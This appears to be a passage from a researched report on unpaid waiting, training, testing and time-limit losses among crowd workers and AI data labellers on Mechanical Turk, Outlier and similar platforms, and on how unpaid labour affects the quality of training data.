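| Tasks in the queue | 0 or 1 | 2 to 5 | 6 or more |
| Share of the session | 39% | 35% | 26% |
| Average time between new tasks | 17 min | 5 min | 3 min |
| Time spent waiting | 25 min | 9 min | 3 min |
| Time spent searching | 15 min | 16 min | 17 min |

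When the queue was almost empty, participants browsed the internet, watched television programmes or played games while their tools looked for tasks. The researchers had asked participants to announce real breaks, so they counted this time as waiting. One participant had set a tool to accept only tasks that paid more than $2.99. After 10 minutes without any, the participant lowered the limit to $1.99, and 12 minutes later the tool had accepted five tasks. When asked about this clip, the participant said that the waiting still counted as working.

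People may reasonably disagree about whether this waiting counts as unpaid labour. Someone watching a film is not working in the usual sense, but this worker could not leave the computer for long without losing tasks, and had to start when a requester chose. If such waiting is excluded, on-call time is smaller and consists mostly of searching.

Participants took one or two breaks of about five minutes each when their queue was moderate, and none when it was full. They also kept looking for more tasks, and 34 times they left one task to catch another. One participant, whose checking looked obsessive on the recording, explained that an alarm rang for each suitable task and that a quick glance was enough to see what had set it off.

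The recordings also include a timeout caused by a queue, a cause that could only be inferred from the plugin's logs. A participant started a psychology task with 20 minutes left on its timer. The requester had estimated 40 minutes, but other workers had reported finishing in about 18. Ten minutes in, the task offered a short rest. The participant checked the timer, saw less than ten minutes left and carried on, saying aloud that there was no time for a break. The task expired anyway, and the participant was not paid. The same participant compared such days to laying track in front of a rushing train, because each task in the queue left barely enough time for the next.

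Participants caught 110 tasks and returned 46 of them (42%), compared with 12.8% in Hara and colleagues' logs. The rate is probably higher because workers who rely on catchers accept tasks first and decide afterwards whether to keep them.

Lascău and colleagues report that participants spent 17% of their working time waiting and searching, but their other figures imply 31%. On average, participants waited for 12 minutes and 49 seconds and searched for 16 minutes and 14 seconds, which is about 29 minutes of a 93½-minute session. Searching alone accounts for 17%, so the researchers may have left out the waiting by mistake.

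Even 31% is uncertain, because the average times for waiting, searching, other unpaid work and tasks add up to only 53 minutes, and the on-call share of that total is 55%. Four participants used a second screen that the software did not record, and the researchers skipped periods when nothing happened on the main screen. The table's minutes for low intensity are also inconsistent, since they include 25 minutes of waiting and 15 of searching, although participants spent an average of only 33 minutes of a session in this state. The table is good evidence that waiting time shrinks as the queue fills while searching time does not, but it is not good evidence of how long either lasts.

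The diary study's 22% is therefore the better estimate for people who live off crowd work, despite the small sample. In the plugin study, hypervigilance took up a smaller share, 11 of about 100 working minutes for the typical worker. But the plugin could not record time spent waiting, and most participants worked on the site for only an hour or two a day.

### Alerts at dinner and at night

Workers could leave their tools running after they stopped for the day, and many did. Of Williams and colleagues' 21 interviewees, 18 checked their task queue by phone when they were away from the computer, and they described doing so in line at the supermarket and at red lights. One did tasks under the table at a boring dinner. Another got up at two in the morning to go to the bathroom, saw an alert for a $20 survey, finished it in 15 minutes and went back to bed. Earning the equivalent of $80 an hour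 gave that worker a clear reason to leave the phone on.

Lehdonvirta heard similar accounts several years earlier. One woman said, "I have gotten out of the shower, mid shower, to work." Lehdonvirta concludes that workers who use alerts in effect let requesters schedule their day, even though they install the software voluntarily.

Some of Williams and colleagues' interviewees resisted this by leaving the room for the evening or making plans with other people so that they could not work. Others enjoyed being reachable. One said the work gave her autonomy and she liked it, but admitted that it was easy to work for 14 hours without a break when there were plenty of tasks.

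In a questionnaire after the interviews, people who used more tools also let work interrupt the rest of their lives more (p = 0.006). But the researchers ran 25 tests, comparing five traits of the workers with five measures of how they separated work from private life. About one test should come out below 0.05 by chance, and two did. The researchers say the sample is too small for substantial claims. If the link is real, it could also run the other way, because people who are happy to be interrupted have more reason to install tools.

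### Platforms that limited the competition

Workers can be paid by the task without being on call, as Lehdonvirta's comparison of Mechanical Turk with two other platforms shows. CloudFactory, which hired students in Kathmandu to transcribe receipts and recordings, set a weekly minimum for each worker to aim for and a maximum that no one could exceed. These were typically 600 and 1,500 rupees, but CloudFactory adjusted both to the amount of work it had from clients, and the maximum rose to 3,500 when demand was high. Because of the maximum, there was always work left for others, and the ten workers interviewed had no significant trouble managing their time.

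They were also mostly well-off students whose parents supported them, so they could have coped with irregular work better than most. Caps also stop people who need more money from earning it.

The other platform, MobileWorks, assigned tasks to workers by algorithm. This removed the race to accept tasks but did not help when there were too few. One man in the Philippines, who had left his job at an outsourcing company to work only for MobileWorks, had received no tasks for three days. He slept and ate in front of his computer and was online for almost 20 hours a day. Uber also assigns rides, and Lascău and colleagues cite a finding that its drivers spend 40% of their working time waiting for a fare. Assignment can reduce searching, but waiting depends on how many workers a platform admits for the work it has. The same is true of companies that sell AI training data, whose workers may wait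 for a whole project instead of a single task.

Lehdonvirta concludes that workers' control over their own hours depends on how much work there is and how badly they need it. Those with another income could ignore an alert, while those who depended on scarce work were constantly on call.

### Stress, sleep and health

None of the studies above tried to diagnose clinical hypervigilance. The plugin recorded which pages workers opened, and the diaries recorded what they did and when, but neither can show whether workers were tense at the time.

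In interviews by Williams and colleagues, workers called the moments when their tools accepted too much work overwhelming and distracting, and one spoke of "constant stress". Several said they could not stop thinking about the tasks they were missing, even with the software switched off. These statements are good evidence that some full-time workers found the alerts stressful. They cannot show how many did, or how badly, because the researchers found participants through worker communities and other participants, and one of their questions, whether people felt they ever stopped working, encourages the answer no. The interviews also include no measure of stress or sleep that could be compared with people in other jobs.

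Lascău and colleagues make a broader claim, that being on call can harm workers' health and wellbeing. Their own studies suggest that workers have limited control over their schedule and pace, and research on other occupations links low control to fatigue, poor sleep and work-related stress. The argument is reasonable, but the researchers did not measure their participants' health, so the claim is a hypothesis about crowd workers.

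It is also uncertain how well findings from other jobs apply to crowd work. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which office workers took 23 minutes on average to return to an interrupted task. Many crowd tasks take less than a minute, so there is little to return to, although a worker interrupted while reading a long legal case may lose as much time as an office worker. On the other hand, most on-call employees have a contract and some guaranteed income. Crowd workers have neither, which could make the uncertainty harder to bear.

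Schlicher, Schulte and colleagues (2021) examine crowd workers' physical health directly in *Flexible, Self-Determined… and Unhealthy?* They point out that crowd work in industrialised countries is often a side job done in leisure time, and that workers have to regulate their own hours. This is a different risk from the one Lascău and colleagues describe. A person with a full-time job who labels images every evening may get too little rest even if tasks are plentiful, while a full-time crowd worker may be tired from waiting for tasks. Researchers who find poor health among crowd workers would have to separate these two causes before attributing it to watching for tasks.

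To study how being on call relates to sleep and stress, researchers could record workers' on-call time with a plugin or diary and ask the same workers each day how they slept and how stressed they felt. They would get more convincing evidence by also having some of these workers switch off their alerts at night for a few weeks and paying them for the tasks they missed.

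## Unpaid time on the platforms that train AI models

Evidence of unpaid time at the companies that now supply much of the human feedback for chatbots comes from surveys, interviews and court papers. It shows which activities go unpaid and how many workers report them, but rarely how long they take. No one appears to have recorded unpaid time on these newer platforms with a plugin or a diary, as researchers did on Mechanical Turk.

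The work has also changed. On Mechanical Turk, workers chose ten-cent tasks from a list. People who want to train chatbots usually apply to an intermediary, take tests, prove their identity and wait for a place on a project. They then study the project's guidelines and do tasks such as writing prompts, comparing two answers to the same question or checking an answer's facts. The intermediary supplies the tasks and decides whether to pay for them, so it does most of what a requester did on Mechanical Turk.

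Many of these companies pay by the hour, but the clock often runs only while a task is open, and sometimes only up to a limit. If it also ran while workers were reading and waiting, an hourly wage could remove much of the unpaid time.

### Who runs the platforms

Scale AI, a San Francisco company, runs Outlier, which has more than 900,000 freelancers, according to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026). Noyb is a European privacy group that has filed complaints against Scale AI. Meta owns 49% of Scale AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which cites Reuters. Scale AI also owns Remotasks, where labellers in Kenya and the Philippines do simpler work for much lower pay.

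Telus and GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese group Hitachi, supply Google with people who rate search results and chatbot answers. GlobalLogic employs some of these raters directly and hires others through at least seven staffing firms. Mercor, Surge, DataAnnotation and Micro1 place professionals such as programmers and lawyers on projects for AI developers, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026).

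Some of this work is not crowd work in the strict sense. Outlier treats its workers as freelancers, as Mechanical Turk did, but many raters at Telus and GlobalLogic are employees and so have a right to the minimum wage.

### A survey of American data workers

The most detailed figures on unpaid time come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity published in September 2025. Between April and July of that year, they surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then shared it on social media and through worker networks. People with a grievance were probably more likely to see it and to answer, so the percentages may be too high for American data workers as a whole.

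Respondents worked for 28 companies, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. They earned a median of $15 an hour and were paid for a median of 29 hours a week. Only about a fifth were independent contractors (23% in the text, 19% in a table), while 36% were full-time employees and 45% were part-time employees.

Of the respondents, 85% had to be on call when there were no tasks, but only 30% were paid for time without tasks. Sixty-six percent spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight.

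The survey does not show how many of the people who waited longest went unpaid, so it gives no overall unpaid share. But the figures do indicate a range. For someone with 29 paid hours, three unpaid hours of waiting would make up 9% of working time and eight hours 22%. With eight hours, the all-time wage would be

$15 × 29 ÷ 37 = $11.76.

The 22% happens to match the on-call share from Lascău and colleagues' diaries, although the survey respondents answered from memory.

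Only 22 of the 160 respondents had ever calculated their hourly pay with waiting time included, and 73% of those 22 believed they had earned less than the minimum wage for some period. People who suspect they earn too little have more reason to do the calculation, so the 73% figure cannot be generalised to the other 138.

In an older Fairwork survey of 752 online workers in 94 countries, reported by Outsource Accelerator, respondents spent about 26.8% of their time on unpaid activities such as looking for jobs and taking tests. The survey covered Scale AI and Appen, but the figure combines all 15 platforms in the study.

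The table compares the kinds of unpaid time on the newer platforms with the closest match on Mechanical Turk.

| Unpaid activity | Closest match on Mechanical Turk | Evidence from the newer platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Entry tests and interviews | Qualification labour, which paid badly | Share of workers who go unpaid; no hours |
| Onboarding and guidelines | Reading a task's instructions | Share who go unpaid; hours for individual workers |
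| Identity checks | None that the studies measured | Complaints; no hours |
| Waiting for projects and tasks | On-call time | Weekly hours in broad bands, from memory |
| Work beyond a time limit | Timeouts | Share who find limits too short; individual accounts |
| Chasing withheld pay | Checking the dashboard, writing to requesters | Individual accounts |

### Tests before the first paid hour

In the survey, 53% of respondents received no pay for the tests that qualified them for jobs. Passing did not guarantee work. One person who had worked for Outlier and other platforms described passing a test and then getting no tasks, which made the whole test unpaid labour.

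Outlier also uses AI to interview workers. The Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* (April 2026) reports that workers in Britain, the United States and Australia had to sit these interviews repeatedly, without pay, to qualify for certain assignments. Several suspected that the company reused the recordings to train AI, which would make the interviews themselves unpaid data work.

A test takes the same time however much work follows, so it lowers hourly pay more on short projects. With three hours of tests and reading, the unpaid share of a worker's time is 10% on a project with 27 paid hours, 33% on one with six, and 100% if the project never starts. Approved tasks on Mechanical Turk at least counted towards the next requester's conditions, whereas a test for one AI project may be of no use for the next.

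### Onboarding and changing guidelines

One worker's hours show how much onboarding can matter. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with people who worked for Outlier and its competitors. John, a prospective PhD student in Brighton, joined Outlier in December 2024 at $15 an hour. Over three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training, an unpaid share of 25%. His all-time wage was therefore at most

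$15 × (1 − 0.25) = $11.25,

well below the British minimum wage, which had been only a few cents under his starting rate. Outlier paid him less for overtime and some extra tasks, so the true figure was probably lower. He spent two of his unpaid hours preparing for a project that never took place.

John's figures cover one person who worked about four hours a week. Someone who stayed on the same project for months would spread the training over far more paid time. Counting all their unpaid time, other Outlier workers estimated that they earned around $4 an hour (a language worker in Portugal), less than $5 (an American) and $7 (a worker in Germany). These are guesses by people who agreed to talk to a journalist about their conditions, but workers from five countries said independently that Outlier mostly did not pay for training and meetings.

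In the American survey, 26% of respondents received no pay for training time. It gives the share as 56% for independent contractors, 25% for employees and 10% for full-time employees. These numbers cannot all be right, because contractors made up about a fifth of the sample, and 56% for them and 25% for everyone else would average more than 30%. The 25% probably refers to part-time employees:

0.19 × 56% + 0.36 × 10% + 0.45 × 25% = 25%,

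which is close to the published 26%. On that reading, contractors were more than five times as likely as full-time employees to train without pay. That is what one would expect if legal status matters, although only about 30 contractors took part.

Employees can also go unpaid for training. A WeLocalize rater in Ohio said the company suggested training instead of requiring it, to avoid paying for it. Guidelines also change after the work has begun. A fact checker in Florida said instructions were revised three or four times in a row, which wasted hundreds of hours of workers' time, some of it paid.

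Outlier says in its British job advertisements that it may pay lower rates for onboarding and overtime. Companies could argue that training also benefits the worker. Milagros Miceli, a sociologist who heads a research unit at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, told AlgorithmWatch that companies present training as a qualification, but that workers can rarely use what they learn outside the project. Much of the training does seem to cover one client's rules for one set of tasks, which supports her view.

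Toxtli and colleagues left reading out of their count of unpaid time. Reading usually took minutes within a task on Mechanical Turk, but on Outlier it can take hours and come before any task, so there is less reason to exclude it.

### Identity checks

Workers on Scale AI's Outlier platform have to pass a biometric check before they can earn anything. According to Bot Mutiny, they submit identity documents and a video of their face to a company called Persona. Noyb, which calls the check invasive, filed five complaints against Scale AI on 27 October 2026, in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. The complaints say that the checks were repeated without explanation. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports Scale AI's response that it discloses its practices and that they require workers' consent.

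The complaints concern data protection and do not seek pay for the time spent on the checks. Nobody has published how long the checks take. Each is probably short, but a worwho fails one or is waiting for the result may be unable to work.

Platforms check accounts partly because some people trade in them. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a messaging group whose organiser, using a Kenyan phone number, offered verified Outlier accounts in the United States, Canada and the Philippines. Another member wanted someone in Spain to open an account for him. This trade exists partly because a worker's country affects what work and pay they can get, and the resulting checks take up honest workers' time.

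### Waiting for a project

Outlier's workers call a lack of tasks the "empty queue". A language worker in Portugal told AlgorithmWatch that people stayed up all night to get tasks. The worker said an e-mail about new work might arrive at one in the morning, and the tasks might be gone by breakfast. A student in Germany got tasks about once a week. An Outlier worker in the American survey said they were stuck on a project with no work because managers would not move anyone off it.

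Workers on Mechanical Turk could at least keep searching the task list for less desirable work. On platforms that assign projects, workers may be able to do little except wait for a message, and they can lose weeks of income while spending only a few minutes actively searching.

Outlier's terms contain no "promise of work". Scale AI told the research organisation SOMO that contributors "choose when and how much they work", according to Tech Policy Press. This is a fair point about people who wait at home for an e-mail and are free to do something else or work for a competitor. It is weaker when a company requires people to be on call, as most of the survey's respondents reported.

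### Work beyond the time limit

Hourly pay with a time limit per task can leave some or all of a worker's time unpaid. AWU-CWA, TechEquity and AlgorithmWatch interviewed workers who described three different rules. A Telus worker said the company paid only up to the estimated time, so reviewing a video for ten minutes on a five-minute estimate brought five minutes' pay. Some Outlier workers got a reduced rate after the limit, and nothing if they had not finished by the end of the extra time. On other Outlier projects, the task expired at the limit and the worker got no pay for it.

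The table applies the rules to one invented task, which pays $15 an hour and has a 60-minute limit. Under the reduced-rate rule, the worker gets half pay for up to 30 more minutes.

| Rule | Task needs 45 minutes | Task needs 75 minutes | Task needs 100 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay stops at the limit | $11.25 | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| Reduced rate, then nothing | $11.25 | $16.88 | $0 |
| Task expires at the limit | $11.25 | $0 | $0 |

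Under an ordinary piece rate, a worker who finishes in 45 minutes would get the full $15 and could start the next task. With capped hourly pay, the company pays less when someone is fast and pays nothing for the extra time when the task takes longer than expected.

Workers sometimes cannot control how long a task takes. A former Outlier worker had two hours to get an AI model to misbehave, and was paid nothing for that time if it didn't. A teacher with a PhD told AlgorithmWatch about spending two hours reworking a document in which the software had flagged two faults. The teacher could find only one before time ran out, and risked getting nothing for the task.

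In the survey, 69% of respondents had to meet average estimated times, and more than half of those said the estimates were often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason at least occasionally, and 33% did so frequently every week. These figures don't measure how many minutes went unpaid. Unpaid time would also vary by project, since Outlier cancelled pay for unfinished tasks on only some of them.

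The platforms could work out how much time goes unpaid. Outlier used an on-screen timer made by the software company Hubstaff, and workers paused it for toilet breaks. The complaints against Scale AI allege that its trackers record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. These records are at least as detailed as those from Toxtli and colleagues' plugin on Mechanical Turk, but they belong to the company.

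### Suspension and withheld pay

Suspended workers can lose their account balance and all future work. In the survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those (about 27% of all respondents) received no pay during the suspension. This is mostly lost income, not unpaid labour, because suspended workers do no tasks. It becomes unpaid labour when the platform keeps the pay for finished work, or when the worker spends hours trying to get it back.

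One Outlier worker in India told AlgorithmWatch that they had worked about five hours a day for around three days and earned roughly $20 to $30. The company then suspended the account, saying in an e-mail that the worker had breached its policy, and paid nothing. The American survey includes the case of a man whose account disappeared with nearly $1,000 in it. He got the account back two years later.

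Remotasks workers in the Philippines also reported late, reduced and missing payments, and said the platform often deactivated their accounts when they complained. Scale AI's spokesperson called payment delays "exceedingly rare", according to Outsource Accelerator. The company's payment records could settle the matter, but workers can see only their own accounts. No study has measured how much time people spend writing to support. One former Outlier worker received only what looked like an automated reply through the formal route, so they went through a friendly manager and regained access after three months.

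### Egypt and Kenya

Workers still do small tasks on open platforms. Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025), in *Data Work in Egypt*, surveyed Egyptian workers on Microworkers and Clickworker between May and September 2024. They collected 639 complete questionnaires in Arabic and held ten focus groups, nearly all in 2025. The platform most respondents had used was Microsoft's UHRS, which workers reach through companies such as Clickworker.

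Respondents spent an average of 12.3 hours a week on the platforms and earned $58.76 a month. The researchers put average pay at $1.22 an hour, slightly above their figure of $1.01 for Egyptian workers in general. But three-quarters of respondents depended on this income to pay their bills, and the largest group had extremely unstable monthly earnings.

The study did not time unpaid work. If the 12.3 hours include searching for tasks, the $1.22 wage roughly covers both paid and unpaid time. If they do not, the true wage is lower. Raymond and colleagues compare the $1.22 with the ILO's 2017 figure of $4.43, but that was a worldwide average that counted only paid hours, so the comparison cannot show whether pay in Egypt has fallen.

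Of the respondents who gave their gender, 41% checked for new work more than once a day. The share was 51% for women and 38% for men, although women earned slightly less. Women were about twice as likely to have no other job (21% against 10%), which may explain part of the difference.

Getting paid also took effort. One participant said that money from UHRS stayed with Clickworker for 39 days, then went to PayPal, and reached the participant's card only at the start of the following month. This could take up to about ten weeks. Of the respondents, 120 used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to bring their earnings into Egypt.

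The Kenyan evidence is mainly testimony. Ephantus Kanyugi is vice-president of the Data Labelers Association, a Nairobi-based group of 800 workers. In Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP, he says that people work up to 20 hours a day for poor pay and "might also not get paid". According to the report, some Remotasks jobs pay about one cent for work that can take several hours. Scale AI told AFP that its hourly rates match or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates. Both statements could be true only if the company's hourly rates assume much shorter working times than the labellers report.

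*'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes the association's campaign for better pay and reports that labellers often earn a few dollars a day. One of its officials, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to annotate pornography for eight hours a day and then start a second job posing as an AI companion. His account covers long hours and psychological harm but gives no figures for unpaid waiting or training. There is apparently no Kenyan survey of this kind of platform work comparable even to the Egyptian one.

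### Lawsuits and investigations

The largest case over unpaid time is *McKinney v. Scale AI*, which former worker Steve McKinney filed in San Francisco in December 2024. He alleged that Scale AI wrongly classified its workers as contractors. *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (New England Biz Law Update, 2025) reports that, according to the complaint, the company advertised $25 to $40 an hour and then reduced or refused pay when projects ran over their time limits. McKinney's lawyers at Clarkson Law Firm also accuse the company of demanding unpaid training and project preparation.

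Scale AI denies liability but agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle the claims. The fund covers people who worked for the company while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026. The court has given the settlement preliminary approval, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million* by the employment law firm King & Siegel. If 10,000 people shared the money equally, each would get $1,250 before any deduction for legal costs.

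Because the parties settled before trial, no judge decided whether Scale AI owed wages for training or overruns. The settlement also doesn't show how many hours went unpaid. It compensates people in one state, although Outlier's workers live all over the world.

Amber Rogowicz worked for Outlier from March to June 2024. In a separate complaint from January 2025, she says she typically worked about ten hours a day and was paid for five, partly because reading instructions and training did not count. This is an unpaid share of 50%, twice John's, but it is a plaintiff's estimate that no court has tested.

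A 2025 class action makes similar allegations against Surge. Dzieza reports in *Another AI data annotation company gets sued* that it concerns wages for the "copious" training and testing that contractors must complete before starting on a project. No outcome appears to be public.

On 9 May 2025 the US Department of Labor dropped an investigation of Scale AI that had begun under President Biden, Gazetteer SF reports. The same day, Chloe Agape, a former employee in New York, sued Scale AI and the staffing firm HireArt over alleged wage theft. She started as a contractor but soon became an employee, so her case may have little bearing on Outlier's freelancers.

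In Europe, noyb's complaints could still affect unpaid time indirectly. According to Bot Mutiny, the group wants regulators to examine how Outlier assigns tasks. If they did, workers might learn why some wait for weeks while others have work.

### Highly paid specialists

Some people who train AI models are offered far more than anyone in the Mechanical Turk studies earned. Bianet reports rates of $150 an hour or more for professionals such as lawyers and investment bankers. In October 2026, some listings offered civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026). In 2025, Outlier advertised $30 to $50 an hour for experts in subjects such as biology. These are advertised rates, often maximums, and don't show how many hours of work a specialist gets.

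Unpaid time matters less to highly paid specialists. Someone who spends ten unpaid hours qualifying for 20 hours of work at $150 an hour still earns $100 an hour overall, while the same ratio would reduce a $15 wage to $10. Specialists may also have other well-paid work, which makes it easier to refuse an unpaid test. But if their projects are short, unpaid time could make up a larger share of their hours than of a rater's, and no one has measured this.

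A degree does not guarantee specialist work either. A biologist with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company had recruited subject experts but gave them specialised work only once. Afterwards they did the same tasks as colleagues without postgraduate degrees.

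## What unpaid labour does to the quality of training data

AI developers buy crowd workers' judgments to train and test models, so unpaid time could harm the developers as well as the workers. The usual argument is that people who spend a quarter or a third of their working time unpaid produce worse data. This is true only if unpaid time changes how people work or who does the work, and that change makes the labels worse. Researchers have often tested how haste, pay and the threat of rejection affect labels, but hardly ever whether unpaid time makes workers hurry or leave.

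Unpaid labour could lower the quality of training data in several ways. Workers may rush or do several tasks at once to make up for lost time. Unpaid time also lowers their hourly pay, and badly paid people may take less care. Workers who are afraid of not being paid may give the answer they think the requester wants. Unpaid tests may drive some people away, so that fewer kinds of people label the data. Workers may also save time by pasting in answers from an AI model.

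### Haste and divided attention

Hurrying seems to harm some kinds of work and not others. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) compared time spent and accuracy on four Mechanical Turk tasks. In one, workers proofread an article of 500 to 700 words containing 20 planted spelling mistakes, and each additional minute was associated with 0.42 more mistakes found. In another, workers judged whether 20 pairs of pictures were identical, and each additional minute was associated with 0.17 more correct answers. Time and accuracy were not significantly linked when workers transcribed handwriting or short audio clips.

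These are correlations, and they may arise because careful people read more slowly. If the time spent reading caused the difference, a proofreader who spent three minutes less would miss about one more of every 20 mistakes.

Unpaid searching does not clearly make workers rush, because the longer a task takes to find, the less a worker gains by hurrying through it. Suppose a task pays 50 cents and takes five minutes. If the next task is always waiting, a worker who finishes in four minutes raises their hourly pay from $6.00 to $7.50, a gain of 25%. If finding each task takes five unpaid minutes, saving the same minute raises hourly pay from $3.00 to $3.33, a gain of only 11%.

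This holds for workers who finish one task before they look for another. Workers whose software queues tasks while they work have a timer running on every task, so they do gain by hurrying. Someone who has to earn a certain amount by the evening and has spent the morning searching for tasks might gain by it too.

The best evidence on divided attention comes from outside crowd work. *The Hidden Cost of Window Management* (2018) summarises research by Adler and Benbunan-Fich (2012), who found that people got more done when they switched between tasks moderately and less when they switched a lot, but that their accuracy fell as they multitasked more. A worker who switches moderately can therefore do more work but less accurately, and still earn more under a piece rate as long as requesters accept the work.

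Yin and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers alternate between two types of task. According to Ho and colleagues, bonuses for good work improved performance, especially when offered right after a switch. One explanation is that switching distracts people and the bonus makes them concentrate again.

Workers also differ in how they like to work. *A Culturally-Aware Tool for Crowdworkers* (2024) includes a questionnaire on whether people prefer to finish one task before starting another or are more engaged when they can switch. If both preferences are common, interruptions may lower the quality of some workers' labels but not others'.

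Some of the workers Williams and colleagues interviewed felt that juggling tasks made their work worse. Nobody appears to have tested this, for instance by comparing the same worker's accuracy when their queue is full and when it is empty.

### Does higher pay bring better work?

In 2009 Mason and Watts published two experiments on Mechanical Turk in which they varied the pay. Workers who earned more did more work, but not better work. Mason and Watts attributed this to "anchoring", in which better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than those who were paid less. The payment method did affect quality, as workers on a quota did better work for less money than workers on a piece rate. Ho and colleagues list four other papers that found no gain in quality from higher pay.

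Their own results were different. They paid 1,000 workers 50 cents each to proofread the article with the 20 mistakes. After accepting the task, some learned that they would get another dollar whatever they did, and some that they would get it if they found 75% of the mistakes that other workers had found. The rest heard nothing about a bonus. Both groups with a bonus found 1.3 more mistakes on average than the group without one. The accuracy bonus was cheaper because not everybody earned it. The average payment was 97 cents, compared with $1.50 for the guaranteed bonus.

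Higher pay also helped in the picture task. Workers who knew in advance that they would get $1.50 gave more correct answers than those who got 50 cents, and workers who could earn the extra dollar by getting 80% right did best of all. But bonuses made no clear difference to transcription:

| Task | Accuracy without a bonus | Effect of a $1 bonus for accuracy | More time, better work? |
|---|---|---|---|
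| Proofreading | Not comparable | 1.3 more mistakes found | Yes |
| Comparing pictures | Not comparable | More correct answers than in any other group | Yes |
| Transcribing handwriting | 95.2% | No significant difference | No |
| Transcribing audio | 75.4% | No significant difference | No |

Ho and colleagues conclude that money improves quality only on tasks where more effort improves it. Most people could already read the handwriting. The researchers had chosen the audio clips for their heavy accents, and workers probably could not make out the remaining words however hard they tried.

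They explain the conflict with earlier experiments by what workers believed about rejection. Workers on their tasks did not know how good their work had to be to be accepted, so higher pay gave them a reason to do more to make sure they were paid. Earlier researchers had mostly used easy tasks, or had given instructions that may have made the standard clearer.

These results allow a rough guess at how paying for unpaid time would affect quality. If a third of a worker's time is unpaid, paying for it at the same rate would raise hourly earnings by half, equivalent to adding 25 cents to the 50-cent proofreading task. Ho and colleagues found that workers caught 1.4 more mistakes for each additional dollar of bonus, so with 25 cents more they would catch about 0.35 more of the 20 mistakes. The true effect could be smaller, since a bonus of five cents made little or no difference.

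That guess applies to a single task of about nine minutes. Someone who spends months on a chatbot project may respond to pay differently, for instance by staying long enough to learn the guidelines.

Good pay does not guarantee good labels. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) paid crowd workers on Prolific £15 an hour, a very high rate for the platform, to decide whether "they" in Reddit comments referred to several people, to one specific person or to nobody in particular. The workers' answers were correct about 69% of the time. In Kummerfeld's test, workers reported earning $22 to $51 an hour on the sentiment task and $8 to $15 on the coreference task, yet those with approval rates below 99% did poorly on both. Neither researcher varied pay within a task, so the same workers might have done worse for lower pay.

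### Fear of rejection and the expected answer

In the proofreading experiment, Ho and colleagues also told half the workers that they would be paid if they found at least one mistake. Among workers without a bonus, those with this guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it. The researchers suggest that workers normally fear rejection and so do more than asked. The fear that leads workers to spend unpaid hours researching requesters may therefore also make them more careful.

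Checking answers against each other can have a similar effect. Shaw, Horton and Chen compared fourteen ways of motivating workers. Workers given no incentive averaged 2.08 correct answers, according to Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011). Penalising workers for disagreeing with others raised that average by almost half an answer, or nearly a quarter. Only one other scheme, in which workers also had to predict how others would respond, did as well.

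A penalty for disagreement makes sense when a question has a right answer, because careful people will tend to agree on it. It creates a different incentive when people can reasonably disagree. Suppose a requester asks three workers whether a comment is offensive, and software rejects any answer that differs from the other two. If 70% of workers find the comment offensive and 30% do not, a worker in the minority who answers honestly has a

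0.7 × 0.7 = 49%

chance of a rejection. If the same worker says the comment is offensive, the risk is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If everyone in the minority did this, the labels would agree perfectly and the developer would never learn that three in ten people saw the comment differently.

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation from 2020 to 2025, found that annotators often report that requesters frown on subjective answers and refuse to pay for work that departs from the instructions. It also found that some workers, especially in poorer countries, suppress their own view and guess "what the requester wants". These reports are good evidence of the pressure on annotators, but they do not show how many labels it changes.

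The measures requesters commonly use would not detect the problem. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. They argue that teams rely too much on agreement between annotators, who may agree because they all misread the instructions in the same way. Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, go further and describe instructions and accuracy scores as tools that impose the requester's worldview on a dataset. A requester could reply that instructions are meant to do this, which is a sufficient answer for a task such as marking brick kilns but less convincing for judging what counts as offensive.

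In *The Making of Performative Accuracy in AI Training* (2025), Zhang, Yang and colleagues used nine months of fieldwork in China to study how companies produce high accuracy scores. Their earlier summary, *Conceptualizing Precision Labor in Artificial Intelligence Training* (2024), reports that one researcher worked in an annotation centre for nine weeks and that the team interviewed 16 AI trainers. Clients typically demanded an accuracy of more than 95%, and one worker spoke of 98% or 99%.

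To reach these targets, reviewers checked the annotators' work, quality inspectors checked it again, and the client's staff checked it a third time. Work that failed could go back for correction. Managers also deducted pay, suspended people and made them retrain without pay. Some workers let the software's output influence their decisions, because people at the centres often treated it as a possible source of the correct answer.

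Contrary to the usual argument, unpaid labour probably raised measured accuracy in these centres, since some of it was training to meet the client's standard. The ethnography cannot show whether the labels also became truer, because it did not compare them with labels from people under less pressure. The workers were also on site with managers, unlike crowd workers at home.

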